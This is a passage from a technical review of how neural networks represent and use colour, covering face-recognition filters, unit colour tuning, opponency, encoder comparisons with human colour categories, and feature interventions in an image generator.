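The scale of the input matters because a channel's effect depends on its weight multiplied by how much the channel varies, and hue varies little across a face. *Human Skin Detection Using RGB, HSV and YCbCr Color Models* (Kolkur, Kalbande and colleagues, 2017) identifies skin by hues from 0° to 50° and saturations from 0.23 to 0.68, along with conditions on the RGB values. In OpenCV's 8-bit format, which stores hue as half the angle and saturation on a scale to 255, these ranges are 25 and about 115 units wide. If the HSV images used this format, a hue weight would have to be about 4.6 times as large as a saturation weight to have the same effect across the range of skin colours.

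Weight decay, a common training technique, discourages such large weights by pulling every weight towards zero at each training step. This is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the square of the weight, so a weight 4.6 times as large has a penalty about 21 times as large. Hue would therefore have to be considerably more useful than saturation to end up with an equal effect on the filter's output.

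In the network trained on copied grey images, the red, green and blue weights started at different random values but ended up almost the same. The three inputs were always identical, so correcting the training errors changed all three sets of weights equally. Weight decay probably removed most of the initial differences, because it shrinks any difference that does not help to reduce the errors. This suggests that weight decay had a strong influence in this study.

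The hue weights may also be small because hue jumps between 360° and 0° at red. A filter can multiply and add, but it cannot wrap an angle round at 360°. Skin hues lie next to the jump, so a slightly pinker patch of cheek or lip can go from 2° to 358°, and any sizeable hue weight would turn this small change in colour into a large change in the filter's output. Training could therefore reduce the hue weights even if hue helped to identify people. Retraining with the cosine and sine of the hue would show whether the jump causes the small weights.

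The value weights are also hard to interpret because value differs from greyscale. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue channels, although *What's color got to do with it?* calls it "effectively just the grayscale". Kolkur and colleagues' rule for skin requires red to be the largest channel, so on skin, value is the red channel. The skin colours (200, 140, 110) and (200, 110, 100) both have a value of 200, but their lumas are 155 and 136, so they differ in a greyscale photograph but not in the value channel.

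The contrast does appear in saturation, which is 0.45 for the first colour and 0.50 for the second. Some of the saturation weights may therefore help the network recover differences in brightness that are missing from value. If so, the network uses even less colour information than the saturation weights suggest, and "value" and "greyscale" are not interchangeable in its first layer.

One could correct for scale by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input channel. A more direct test would be to give the trained HSV network images with a constant hue and measure how much its accuracy falls. The pictures of the weights are weaker evidence than either, and Bhatta and colleagues write that the pictures do not prove the absence of useful colour information. The RGB filters are easier to interpret because all three inputs have the same scale and none has a jump like the one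 in hue.

### A first layer with one filter

To find out which information matters most, Bhatta and colleagues reduced the first layer of ResNet-50 from 64 filters to four, two and one. A single filter produces one number for each position in the image, so the network must compress three colour channels into one before any further processing.

Accuracy hardly changed. The average was 97.25% with one filter and 97.34% with two or four, compared with 97.28% for the usual 64.

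They then compared the filters with the formula for luma. They added up each filter's nine weights per channel, giving three numbers that describe its response to a patch of uniform colour. With a single filter, these numbers were close to the three luma weights in both size and proportion. The network had learned something very close to ordinary greyscale conversion, though it could have learned any other mixture, such as red minus green. With two or four filters, one again converted the image to grey, while the others seemed to detect edges or skin.

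This supports the interpretation of the RGB weights without depending on how HSV encodes hue. It shows that brightness is the most useful single channel for this task and that the network can do the task without the others. It doesn't prove that a network with 64 filters ignores colour, since the skin detectors suggest that training finds some use for colour when the network has enough filters. The sums are also of little use for studying edge detectors, because an edge detector's positive and negative weights can cancel out in every channel, which hides any difference between its responses to coloured edges.

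Results on one benchmark, CPLFW, suggest that colour might help networks match faces photographed from different angles. The single-filter network scored 93.75%, compared with an average of 94.07% for the usual design. With ArcFace, grey training lowered the score to 93.68% for ResNet-50, and from 92.39% to 91.88% for ResNet-18. But it did not lower ResNet-101's score with ArcFace, and lowered it by only 0.22 points with AdaFace.

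### Skin colour and grey photographs in the training data

Bhatta and colleagues also looked for reasons in the photographs. If skin colour identified people, different photographs of one person should have similar average skin colours. They used a segmentation network to find the skin above the upper lip, excluding the eyes and eyebrows, and averaged its red, green and blue values. For each photograph, they checked whether the other photograph with the nearest average showed the same person.

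The 2024 version used 50 photographs of each of four people with very different skin tones. The nearest photograph showed the same person about two thirds of the time, compared with about a quarter by chance. The extended version repeated the experiment ten times with up to 200 randomly selected people and ten photographs of each. As the number of people grew, the share of correct matches fell towards chance. Web photographs vary so much in lighting that one person's skin can have very different colours in different photographs.

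Skin colour can be informative even if the share falls. Suppose it divided 200 people perfectly into 20 groups of ten but did not distinguish people within a group. The nearest photograph would then show the right person only about 9% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Skin colour could still be useful in combination with other cues.

The average also discards the layout of the face. It includes brightness as well as colour, so average brightness does no better in the test than average hue, yet grey photographs are enough to identify people very accurately. Patterns of colour, such as the contrast between lips and skin or the colour of the eyes, might also be more informative than the average. The test therefore explains why overall skin colour is a poor cue, but not why a network would ignore colour altogether.

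Another possible reason is that the training collections contain grey photographs. To recognise the same person in a grey photograph and a colour one, a network might learn to ignore colour. These photographs are a small share of the images but affect many people:

| Collection | Grey images | People with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | 7.6% | 60% |
| Glint360K | 6% | 43% |
| WebFace4M | 6% | 34% |

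In the 2024 version, a ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace on all of WebFace4M in RGB scored 97.43%, and one trained without the grey photographs scored 97.38%. With AdaFace, the scores were 97.32% and 97.31%. Removing the grey photographs therefore did not help the network benefit from colour.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove equal reliance on colour. But Bhatta and colleagues drew the filters of networks trained without the grey photographs, and most of the filters still responded to light and dark, so grey training images aren't needed to produce this result. Their search for grey photographs required exactly equal channel values, so some photographs with a faint tint, such as old sepia prints, probably remained in the training data.

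### Other photographs and other tasks

Later work suggests that colour can still matter when photographs are hard to match. Andreas, Schlett and Busch (2026), in *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes*, compressed frontal portraits to fit in a printed barcode and matched them using a vision transformer trained with AdaFace. They optimised the settings for seven compression formats, with and without colour.

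Grey worked best for six of the seven formats when the portraits were compared only with other frontal photographs. When side views and other poses were included, colour worked best for every format except JPEG. This was because JPEG often could not make a colour file small enough.

The contrast is clearest for the grey JPEG files, because their settings were the same in both comparisons. With these files, the matcher missed 22 of 6,968 same-person pairs among frontal photographs, compared with 32 for uncompressed portraits. With all poses included, it missed 34 of 39,857, compared with four for uncompressed portraits and six for the best compressed colour files. The two comparisons used different thresholds, so their totals cannot be compared with each other.

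Compression makes these results harder to interpret. Dropping colour leaves more of the 1,024 bytes for detail, which Andreas and colleagues think explains why grey did better on frontal photographs. JPEG also differs from the other formats in more than colour. Even so, the results support Bhatta and colleagues' conclusion that grey is enough for clear frontal photographs, but cast some doubt on whether it is enough for harder ones.

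Other face tasks can depend more on hue. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) used an image generator to make skin redder or yellower while keeping its lightness about the same. They then tested commercial systems that classify faces as smiling or not. Redder skin lowered Microsoft Azure's accuracy on unsmiling faces from 80.84% to 69.76% and raised it on smiling faces from 97.29% to 99.00%, so the system had evidently become more likely to answer "smiling". Its accuracy at classifying gender barely changed, from 98.31% to 98.37%.

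The smile result may not be due to hue alone. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that the generator also altered other features, such as the background and the direction of gaze. If people with redder faces smiled more often in the generator's training photographs, the edit could have added a slight smile. But the effect is not limited to one classifier, since the accuracy of Amazon's system on unsmiling faces also fell, from 93.66% to 86.38%.

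In face recognition, unusually, the correct answer stays the same under any lighting, so training on web photographs rewards a network for ignoring many changes in colour. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that colour could be more useful in a system that always photographs faces under the same light and against the same background.

Colour contributes more to recognising objects than to recognising faces. When Mishkin and colleagues trained and tested their small ImageNet network on grey images, it made about 11% more errors than with colour. For the single-channel face ResNet-18 with ArcFace, the increase was about 4%. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes can still identify an object's class from the internal activations of vision networks when images are greyscale, but that doing so is harder.

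A deeper network cannot make up for missing colour when colour defines the class. A red light of (255, 0, 0) and a green light of (0, 130, 0) both have a luma of 76. If the lights have the same shape and position, their greyscale images are identical, and every network has to give them the same label.

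## Measuring the colour responses of units and layers

Bhatta and colleagues could inspect the first layer of a face network directly because its weights multiply the pixels themselves. *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection* (2026) turns such an inspection into a score. At each position in a filter, it splits the three weights into a part that is equal for red, green and blue, and a remainder. With E_L for the total squared size of the equal parts and E_C for that of the remainders, the score is:

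ColorScore = E_C / (E_L + E_C)

A filter with weights of +1 for red and −1 for green scores 1, and one with equal weights scores 0. A filter that converts an image to greyscale with the usual weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 scores 0.25, so a filter with a moderate score may not distinguish hues.

In deeper layers, the weights multiply the outputs of other units, so there are no red, green and blue weights to read. Researchers instead give the network chosen images and record how the units respond.

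### Colour images and grey copies

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each unit's activation on colour photographs with its activation on grey copies. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, using about 3,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object and another 15,000 from ImageNet. For a convolutional unit, they averaged the feature map to get one number per image. If a_j(i) is the activation of unit j on colour image i, and a_j(i′) is its activation on the grey copy, the colour sensitivity over N images is:

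s_j = (1/N) × Σ a_j(i) − (1/N) × Σ a_j(i′)

They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the absolute value of s_j exceeded two standard deviations of the scores in its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer of VGG-19 met this criterion, with small variations.

This steady percentage is weak evidence of how much colour matters in each layer, because the threshold depends on the spread of that layer's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, 4.6% of the layer's units pass, however much colour changes their activations.

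Rafegas and Vanrell found a much higher share, 32%, in VGG-M, a related network. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the difference to the photographs, since Engilberge and colleagues used classes such as planes and sheep that have no characteristic colour. The two percentages are also not directly comparable because the studies used different definitions. Rafegas and Vanrell gave each unit a selectivity index based on its activations for colour and grey images, according to *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (2023).

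Averaging before taking the difference can also hide a response to hue. Suppose colour raises a unit's activation by 1 on photographs of tomatoes and lowers it by 1 on photographs of limes. With equal numbers of each, s_j is zero, although the unit separates the two fruits by colour. Averaging the absolute change across images would detect this response.

Engilberge and colleagues also measured whether each unit responded more strongly to some classes than others. They added up its activations for each of the 20 classes and converted the totals into shares. The standard deviation of these shares, divided by its largest possible value, gives a score from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. On average, deeper layers were less sensitive to colour and more selective for class.

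One unit in VGG-19's last convolutional layer responded most strongly to yellow among plain colours, and the photographs that activated it most all showed buses. Engilberge and colleagues call it a "yellow bus" unit, but its class score was only 0.22, which means it favours buses but also responds to many other things. If the other 19 classes contributed equally, buses would account for about 26% of its total activation, compared with 5% if all 20 classes had equal shares.

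### Tuning curves from plain colours

Engilberge and colleagues made 100 single-colour images to find the preferred hues of the colour-sensitive units. They set saturation and value to 1, raised the hue in steps of 0.01 of the colour circle (3.6°), and plotted the units' tuning curves.

Most curves had one or two peaks, even in deep layers. Some units responded to one hue, such as red or yellow. A unit in the first fully connected layer had peaks at both red and green, and another in the fourth block responded to almost every hue except one narrow range.

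As with other hue-only images, a response may come from luma instead of hue. Luma is 76 for red, 226 for yellow, 150 for green, 179 for cyan, 29 for blue and 105 for magenta. A unit that responds only to luma would have three peaks, at yellow, cyan and magenta. If it did not respond below a luma of 200, it would have a single peak at yellow and look like a yellow detector.

The earlier comparison with grey copies should exclude a unit of this kind, since a grey copy has the same luma as the original. It would not exclude a unit that combines colour with brightness, so the bus unit's yellow peak could come partly from the brightness of yellow.

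*Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* (2023) used a stricter test to find units that respond to red. It compared red surfaces with grey ones at three levels of luminance and three levels of saturation, and kept only units that responded more to red in every comparison. A unit that merely responds more to brighter surfaces would fail this test.

Tests with plain images also miss units that respond only to edges. A filter with positive weights on its left side and equally large negative weights on its right outputs zero for any uniform colour, even if it responds strongly to a boundary between red and green. Engilberge and colleagues found colour-sensitive units that did not activate for any of the 100 images, presumably because the images had no shape or texture.

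### Recolouring natural patches

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, avoided this problem by testing each unit on a pattern it already responded to. For each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they searched ImageNet's training photographs for the patch that activated it most. They then divided the patch into segments with k-means clustering, which groups pixels of similar colour, and changed the hue and chroma of one segment at a time.

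These changes left the pattern of light and dark intact. Flachot and Gegenfurtner used a colour space based on the main directions of variation among ImageNet's pixels, rather than HSV. One direction runs from dark to light, and the other two form a plane of colours. Hue is an angle in this plane and chroma is the distance from grey, so they do not correspond exactly to hue and saturation in HSV.

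In his summary of the work, Flachot writes that tuning changed with depth. Units that covered only a few pixels usually preferred one hue across the whole patch. Once units covered about ten pixels, in the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of the VGG networks, many were double-opponent, meaning they responded to a contrast between opposite colours in neighbouring areas. Deeper units could prefer up to three hues, each in its own segment. The preferred hues were spread widely in early layers but mostly lay along a line from blue to orange in late ones.

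Colour responses were strong in the last convolutional layer of all three networks, whereas Engilberge and colleagues had found that average sensitivity declined with depth. The choice of images could explain the difference. A deep unit may respond only to a rare pattern, so its activation and the effect of colour on it are both small when averaged over thousands of photographs. On its preferred patch, the unit is highly active and colour can change its activation a lot.

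Selecting the patch with the highest activation from so many photographs introduces a bias. Almost any change to that patch will lower the activation, so its original colour will usually look like the preferred one. The preferred hues may therefore partly reflect which colours are common in ImageNet.

It is fairer to compare two changes to the same patch. Giving a segment a wrong hue was likely to lower the unit's activation more than making the segment grey. The networks' answers followed the same pattern as in Singh and colleagues' tests with wrong colours, but accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90° from the original, not 180°. One possible reason is that some units responded to two hues in the same segment, usually on opposite sides of the hue circle, so the opposite colour could still activate them.

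A unit's colour tuning may also differ between shapes. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, found that colour and form coding became increasingly interdependent in deeper layers. The effect was much weaker in networks with random weights, so it came mainly from training. It was at least as large in a network trained on objects without their natural colours, so it did not depend on pairings such as yellow with the shape of a banana. A deep unit's tuning curve measured on one patch is therefore a poor predictor of its response to the same colours on another object.

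### Opponent units and narrow layers

None of these tuning curves shows which colours inhibit a unit. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, borrowed a definition of colour opponency from experiments on nerve cells. A unit is colour-opponent if one hue raises its activation above a baseline and another lowers it below that baseline. They used the activation on a black image as the baseline and tested every whole-number hue from 0° to 359°.

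A filter with weights of +1 for red and −1 for green passes this test, because red raises its output and green lowers it. The test rejects a simple brightness filter with equal positive weights, because every hue raises its output above its output for black. It does so even though the colours have the same uneven luma as those used by Engilberge and colleagues.

Harris and colleagues trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10. Each had two layers meant to resemble the retina, followed by up to four layers for later visual processing. They varied the width of the second layer from 32 feature maps to one and trained each combination of width and depth ten times. When the second layer had only one feature map, nearly all of its units were colour-opponent. The share of opponent units fell in the next layer and rose again in the one after that. The most common pairing was green against magenta, which are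 opposite colours.

Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer forces the network to find an efficient colour code. A unit that calculates green minus magenta can signal either colour by raising or lowering its output. Later layers can turn this signal into responses to more specific hues.

A narrow layer does not always have this effect. The single first-layer filter in Bhatta and colleagues' face network nearly converted images to greyscale, so uniform colours of every hue would raise its output. The difference is probably due to the task, since colour is more useful for the CIFAR-10 classes than for identifying faces. Harris and colleagues also found fewer colour-opponent units when they trained their networks to read house numbers, and these units were only slightly more common in narrow layers.

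The percentages on CIFAR-10 are also high partly because the definition of opponency sets no minimum effect size. A filter with weights of +1 for red, +1 for green and −0.01 for blue counts as opponent because blue slightly lowers its output. The percentages measure how many units cross the baseline, but not how strong the opponency is in each unit.

In one of several control experiments on where the opponent units came from, Harris and colleagues found none in networks with random initial weights, and they conclude that training creates them. This may be weaker evidence than it appears. If the units started with no constant term, their activation on a black image would be zero, and an activation function that sets negative sums to zero could never take them below that baseline.

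Training on images with randomly reordered red, green and blue channels is a better control. It removed most of the colour-opponent units but left units that respond to opposing patterns of light and dark. Opponent colour coding therefore seems to develop only when colours are consistently related to the labels.

In another control, the researchers shifted the hue of every training image by 90°. A group of units that had preferred orange-red now preferred green, exactly 90° away, so their tuning came from the colours in the photographs. Most other units still preferred hues at which the red, green and blue values are 0 or 255, which means their tuning came partly from the RGB format.

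It is unclear how well these results apply to large networks. On ImageNet photographs, opponent units were less common, and only the narrowest networks showed part of the same organisation. But those networks labelled just 5% to 20% of the images correctly, so they had not learned the task well.

### Hue sensitivity from gradients

The height of a tuning curve shows how strongly a unit responds to a hue, and its slope shows how much that response changes when the hue changes slightly. Calculating the slope requires no extra images. The software that trains a network can calculate how an activation A changes with each red, green and blue value, and the conversion formulas show how those values change with hue. Combining the two gives the slope.

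Harris and colleagues used HSL with a saturation of 1 and a lightness of 0.5, which gives the same colours as HSV with S = V = 1. Between red at 0° and yellow at 60°, red stays at 1, blue stays at 0 and green rises from 0 to 1. For a uniform image, with A as a function of its three colour values, the slope is therefore:

∂A/∂H = (1/60) × ∂A/∂G

From 60° to 120°, red falls from 1 to 0 while green and blue stay fixed, so the slope is −(1/60) × ∂A/∂R. Within each 60° range, the slope depends on a single channel, and it changes abruptly where one range meets the next. Apparent sensitivity to small changes of orange is therefore just sensitivity to the green channel.

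Luma also affects the slope. For a unit that responds only to luma, the slope is 0.587/60 per degree between red and yellow, where only green changes, but 0.114/60 between green and cyan, where only blue changes. The unit therefore appears about five times as sensitive to hue around orange as it does between green and cyan, although it does not respond to hue itself.

Harris and colleagues added up the activations in the narrow layer and calculated the slope of the total. The slope changed almost linearly with hue within each range in deep networks with narrow layers, but followed a more complicated curve in shallow networks with wide layers. However, adding the activations first lets opposite responses cancel. If one unit has a slope of +1 and another has a slope of −1, their total has a slope of zero, even though both units respond to the change.

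Squaring each slope before adding avoids this. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, measured a layer's sensitivity as:

Σ (∂a_j / ∂H)²

The researchers used uniform images in HSV and averaged the result over different saturations and values. In a ResNet-18, the layers were most sensitive to the hues that occur most often in ImageNet. When they retrained the network on photographs with every hue shifted by 90°, the sensitivity curve shifted correspondingly.

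This retraining helps rule out luma as the cause. Yellow is brighter than blue regardless of which photographs a network trains on, so peaks caused only by brightness would have stayed in place.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how networks learn. They analysed a linear network trained to reproduce its input images. Its response to each principal component, one of the main patterns of variation in the images, grows at a rate proportional to that component's standard deviation. A perfect solution would reproduce every component equally well, but a network trained for a limited time is still more sensitive to the common ones. A layer's high sensitivity to orange may therefore mean that orange is common in the training images, even if it is not especially useful for telling the labels apart.

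### Colour categories in a trained network

People divide the continuous colour circle into categories such as green and blue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network does something similar. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and replaced only its output layer. They trained the new layer to classify the colour of a single word in an image, using between four and nine narrow bands of hue. They then tested the network on the whole colour circle to find the borders where its answer changed.

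The researchers repeated this many times, moving the training bands slightly each time. The borders stayed largely in place, and the researchers identified seven of them. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands. The stability of the borders overlapped by 74% with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48% with one in which the borders moved freely.

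To check that the borders did not come from luminance alone, de Vries and colleagues varied the brightness of the background and added distracting elements of different brightness. The borders moved somewhat but stayed similar. Ten people who matched colours in a comparable task had borders in similar places.

The original task affected the colour borders. The researchers trained another ResNet-18 on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. It also had some stable borders, but they did not divide the colour circle into categories like those people use.

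### Comparing whole encoders with human colour categories

Many current systems use a pretrained network as an encoder, which converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs then use the embedding to label, search or describe the image. Information about colour may be spread across hundreds of these numbers, so researchers compare whole embeddings instead of looking for single units that respond to colour.

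*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision transformers with COLIBRI, a model of human colour naming. Its developers surveyed 2,496 people and defined 86 overlapping categories based on hue, saturation and intensity. A colour can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red", so COLIBRI describes each colour by its degree of membership in each of the 86 categories.

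Igali and Shamoi made images of 330 standard colour samples, first as flat patches and then as shaded spheres. For every pair of samples, they calculated the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They did the same for the COLIBRI descriptions, ranked both sets of distances and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

An encoder could get a high correlation simply because similar colours have similar names. The researchers therefore also calculated a partial correlation that removes the part explained by ordinary colour difference. Let r_mf be the correlation of the model's distances with COLIBRI's, r_ml their correlation with a standard measure of perceived colour difference, and r_fl the correlation between COLIBRI's distances and that measure. Then:

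p = (r_mf − r_ml × r_fl) / √((1 − r_ml²) × (1 − r_fl²))

For example, if r_mf is 0.5, r_ml is 0.6 and r_fl is 0.8, p is only 0.04. Almost all of the apparent match with human categories would then come from ordinary colour difference.

The table shows seven of the eleven encoders.

| Encoder | Training | Correlation, flat patches | Correlation, spheres | Partial correlation, spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
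| MAE-large | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.467 |
| MAE-base | Reconstructing hidden patches | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.455 |
| DINOv2-base | Self-distillation | 0.524 | 0.576 | 0.248 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.207 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.237 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Captions | 0.499 | 0.543 | 0.277 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Captions | 0.352 | 0.444 | −0.027 |

The two masked autoencoders (MAE) matched human categories best. An MAE is trained to reconstruct the missing patches of an image, so it has to reproduce their colours correctly. Self-distillation instead trains a network to match the outputs of another version of itself. OpenCLIP's partial correlation is about zero, so ordinary colour difference accounts for its match with COLIBRI.

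Shading affected the scores of some encoders. CLIP-B's correlation rose from 0.400 on flat patches to 0.563 on shaded spheres, while the MAE scores hardly changed. Testing only flat colours would have exaggerated the gap between CLIP-B and the MAE encoders.

Igali and Shamoi then measured the correlation at every layer of every encoder, using the average of the patch descriptions. The MAE networks had the highest correlations at nearly every depth and were the only ones whose correlation did not fall towards the output. In the encoders trained on captions, the correlation started high and declined steadily, and DINOv2 showed a similar pattern. Of the two networks trained on ImageNet labels, the smaller one's correlation fell early and then partly recovered, but the larger one's dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low.

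A last experiment used natural photographs with colour labels for both the main object and the background. Igali and Shamoi trained one linear probe to predict the object's colour from the embedding and another to predict the background's. They used 7,997 photographs for the object probe and compared the two probes on the 7,744 of these that also had a valid background label. For encoders trained on captions, the object probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the background probe. The gap was 7 to 11 points for DINOv2 and the networks trained on ImageNet labels, and 0 to 2 points for MAE.

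Igali and Shamoi conclude that MAE represents colour across the whole image, while training on captions ties colour more closely to the object. Part of this difference may come from how they obtained the embeddings. For MAE they averaged all the patches, including the background, but for the networks trained on captions or labels they used a single summary embedding. The layer-by-layer results do not have this problem, because the averaging was the same for every encoder.

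The encoders also differed in their training images, size and patch size, so the results do not prove that reconstruction caused the difference. COLIBRI's categories also include intensity and saturation, so a high correlation does not measure hue alone.

### Small colour differences

Agreement on broad colour categories does not show whether an encoder separates nearly identical colours as people do. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 50 encoders, including CNNs and vision transformers. They used 18 reference colours and chroma levels of 5, 20, 60 and 80 in CIELAB, at constant lightness. For each reference, a standard formula for perceived colour difference defines the surrounding region of colours that people cannot tell apart from it. These regions are roughly elliptical, and their size and orientation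 vary between colours.

The researchers sampled 250 colours inside each region and 250 just outside it, and made a uniform image of each. They then selected the 250 colours whose embeddings were closest to that of the reference. The score was the number of colours in both the selected set and the human region, divided by the number in either, so a perfect match would score 1.

The best encoder, AIMv2, scored about 0.22, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that no encoder has thresholds close to those of people. The absolute scores need caution because a random choice would score higher, at about 0.33. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would include about 125 from inside the region, and the two sets together would contain about 375 colours, which gives a score of 125/375.

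Every encoder therefore scored below chance by the stated formula. This is hard to believe, because the colours nearest the reference are all inside the region and should usually have similar embeddings. The calculation may have differed from the description, or the conversion to RGB may have distorted the samples, since many colours with a chroma of 80 at this lightness are outside the RGB range.

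If the same problem affected all the encoders equally, their ranking could still be informative. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, generally scored highest. Encoders trained with language were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, and VGG16, an old CNN, was competitive with much larger networks. Scores were lowest for blues, especially at high chroma. The ranking changed little across hues and chroma levels.

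The similarity maps around each reference do not depend on this score. In all the encoders, similarity fell faster in some directions than in others, and in DINOv2 the direction often matched the long axis of the human region. However, the shape and extent of the encoders' regions often differed from those of the human regions.

### Hue against chroma

To compare sensitivity to hue with sensitivity to chroma, a researcher has to put an angle and a distance on the same scale. At a distance r from grey, a hue change of δ degrees moves a colour by about

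r × δ × π / 180

so at r = 0.5, a change of 2° is a move of 0.017. The researcher can then ask whether people notice this more easily than an equally long move towards or away from grey.

Hedjar, Morimoto and colleagues (2024), in *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, report that hue has an advantage over chroma for orange-like colours but not for purplish ones. They recorded magnetic signals from people's brains during a task with coloured discs. The signals changed more when orange-like discs differed in hue than when they differed in chroma, and more than when purplish discs differed in either. People were also better at telling the colours of computer-rendered objects apart by hue than by chroma, but only for orange-like colours.

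The researchers then used linear probes to estimate thresholds in networks trained to recognise objects or to match images with text, and found a similar advantage for hue. In several image collections, most object colours were also in the orange-like range. Hedjar and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to the colours in people's surroundings and in the networks' training images. This is consistent with Benjamin and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to common hues, but that finding alone doesn't explain why hue has an advantage over chroma.

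The comparison also depends on the colour space. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Importance of hue*, note that in spaces based on the eye's colour signals, colours at an equal distance from grey do not always look equally saturated. Part of the advantage for hue could therefore come from how the space scales its axes.

Flachot also concludes that networks are more sensitive to hue than to chroma, but his evidence comes from large changes, such as replacing a segment's colour with a very different hue or with grey. Hedjar and colleagues' thresholds are the smallest changes that people or probes can detect. A network could be more sensitive to hue in one of these tests but not the other.

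### Testing whether a colour response affects the output

Later weights can cancel out colour information that can be decoded from a layer with a probe, as with the yellow unit in the lemon-and-lime example. If a change of hue raises two activations by 1 each, a probe can detect the change, but a "lemon" score equal to the first activation minus the second stays the same. The network's answer also stays the same if the change raises the scores for all labels equally, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

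Testing a unit's effect requires changing its activation and running the remaining layers. In a classifier, one could record the unit's activation on a grey copy of a photograph, insert that number while the network processes the colour version, and see whether the label changes. Engilberge and colleagues did not test their "yellow bus" unit this way, so it is unclear whether VGG-19 needs it to recognise a yellow bus.

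In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) carried out such an intervention in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates a picture from a written prompt by removing noise in four steps. They trained substitute networks to imitate parts of the model's layers. These networks use many features, but only a few are active at once. One feature was active on red areas, whatever the object.

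The model often fails to produce an unusual colour when prompted for one. For example, it generates a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. The researchers multiplied the red feature's activation by −80 and generated 30 images for each of eight prompts. They also tried suppressing three more features along with it, and compared four ways of choosing those three. A person judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

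| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With three often active together with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three that contribute to it | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

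Suppressing the red feature alone raised the share of images with the requested colour by 20 percentage points and destroyed no objects, which is direct evidence that the feature can influence the colour of the output. However, 43.8% of the images still had the wrong colour, so the feature was not the only source of red.

The method in the last row used features that fed into the red feature, including some linked to typically red objects. It gave the requested colour most often, although its lead over using features often active together with the red feature was not statistically significant. It destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, or about 33 of 240, and 30 of these came from the prompt for a blue strawberry. Without that prompt, it destroyed about 1% of objects. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing its associations with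 red also removes the fruit.

Multiplying an activation by −80 puts the later layers in a state that rarely or never occurs normally, whereas setting it to zero would show what the model does without the feature. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can change the colour, but not how much of the red it normally causes.

A smaller test shows why an intervention with no visible effect is also hard to interpret. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", strengthening the model's blue features alone did not change the picture, and suppressing its red features alone mostly produced a green apple. Doing both produced a blue apple in three of five images, so the blue features could affect the output, but only when the red ones were suppressed.

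## Working out what a drop in accuracy shows

Suppose a network labels 80% of a set of photographs correctly, but only 65% after a researcher replaces every hue with red. The 15-point drop could mean that the network relied on hue. It could also mean that the network makes more errors because reddened photographs are unfamiliar, or that the whole loss comes from a few labels for strongly coloured objects. Further tests can help separate these explanations.

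### Unfamiliar images

A trained network can fail on altered images simply because it never saw any like them in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs labelled 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New ResNet-50s trained on altered photographs averaged 63.53% over five runs. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, but the first network could not use it.

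A model can also depend on inputs that contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 numbers each. Only four contained the signal, but all 16 shared a much stronger random disturbance. A linear model can use the other 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four. When the researchers removed those 12 without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, presumably because the disturbance no longer cancelled out. A retrained model kept its accuracy until they began removing the four. A vision network could use saturation in a similar way, to correct its estimate of brightness, so removing saturation could lower accuracy even if saturation did not differ between the labels.

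Retraining can also put an upper limit on how much of a loss comes from missing information. In *The Shape of Events*, the student that trained partly on greyscale photographs scored 69.5% on them. Another student, trained in the same way except that its teacher's lessons used colour photographs, scored about the same as the first in colour (74.7%) but only 63.0% in greyscale. Experience with greyscale images therefore recovers about 6.5 of the 11.8 points that the second student lost. Missing information can explain at most the other 5.2, and better training might reduce that.

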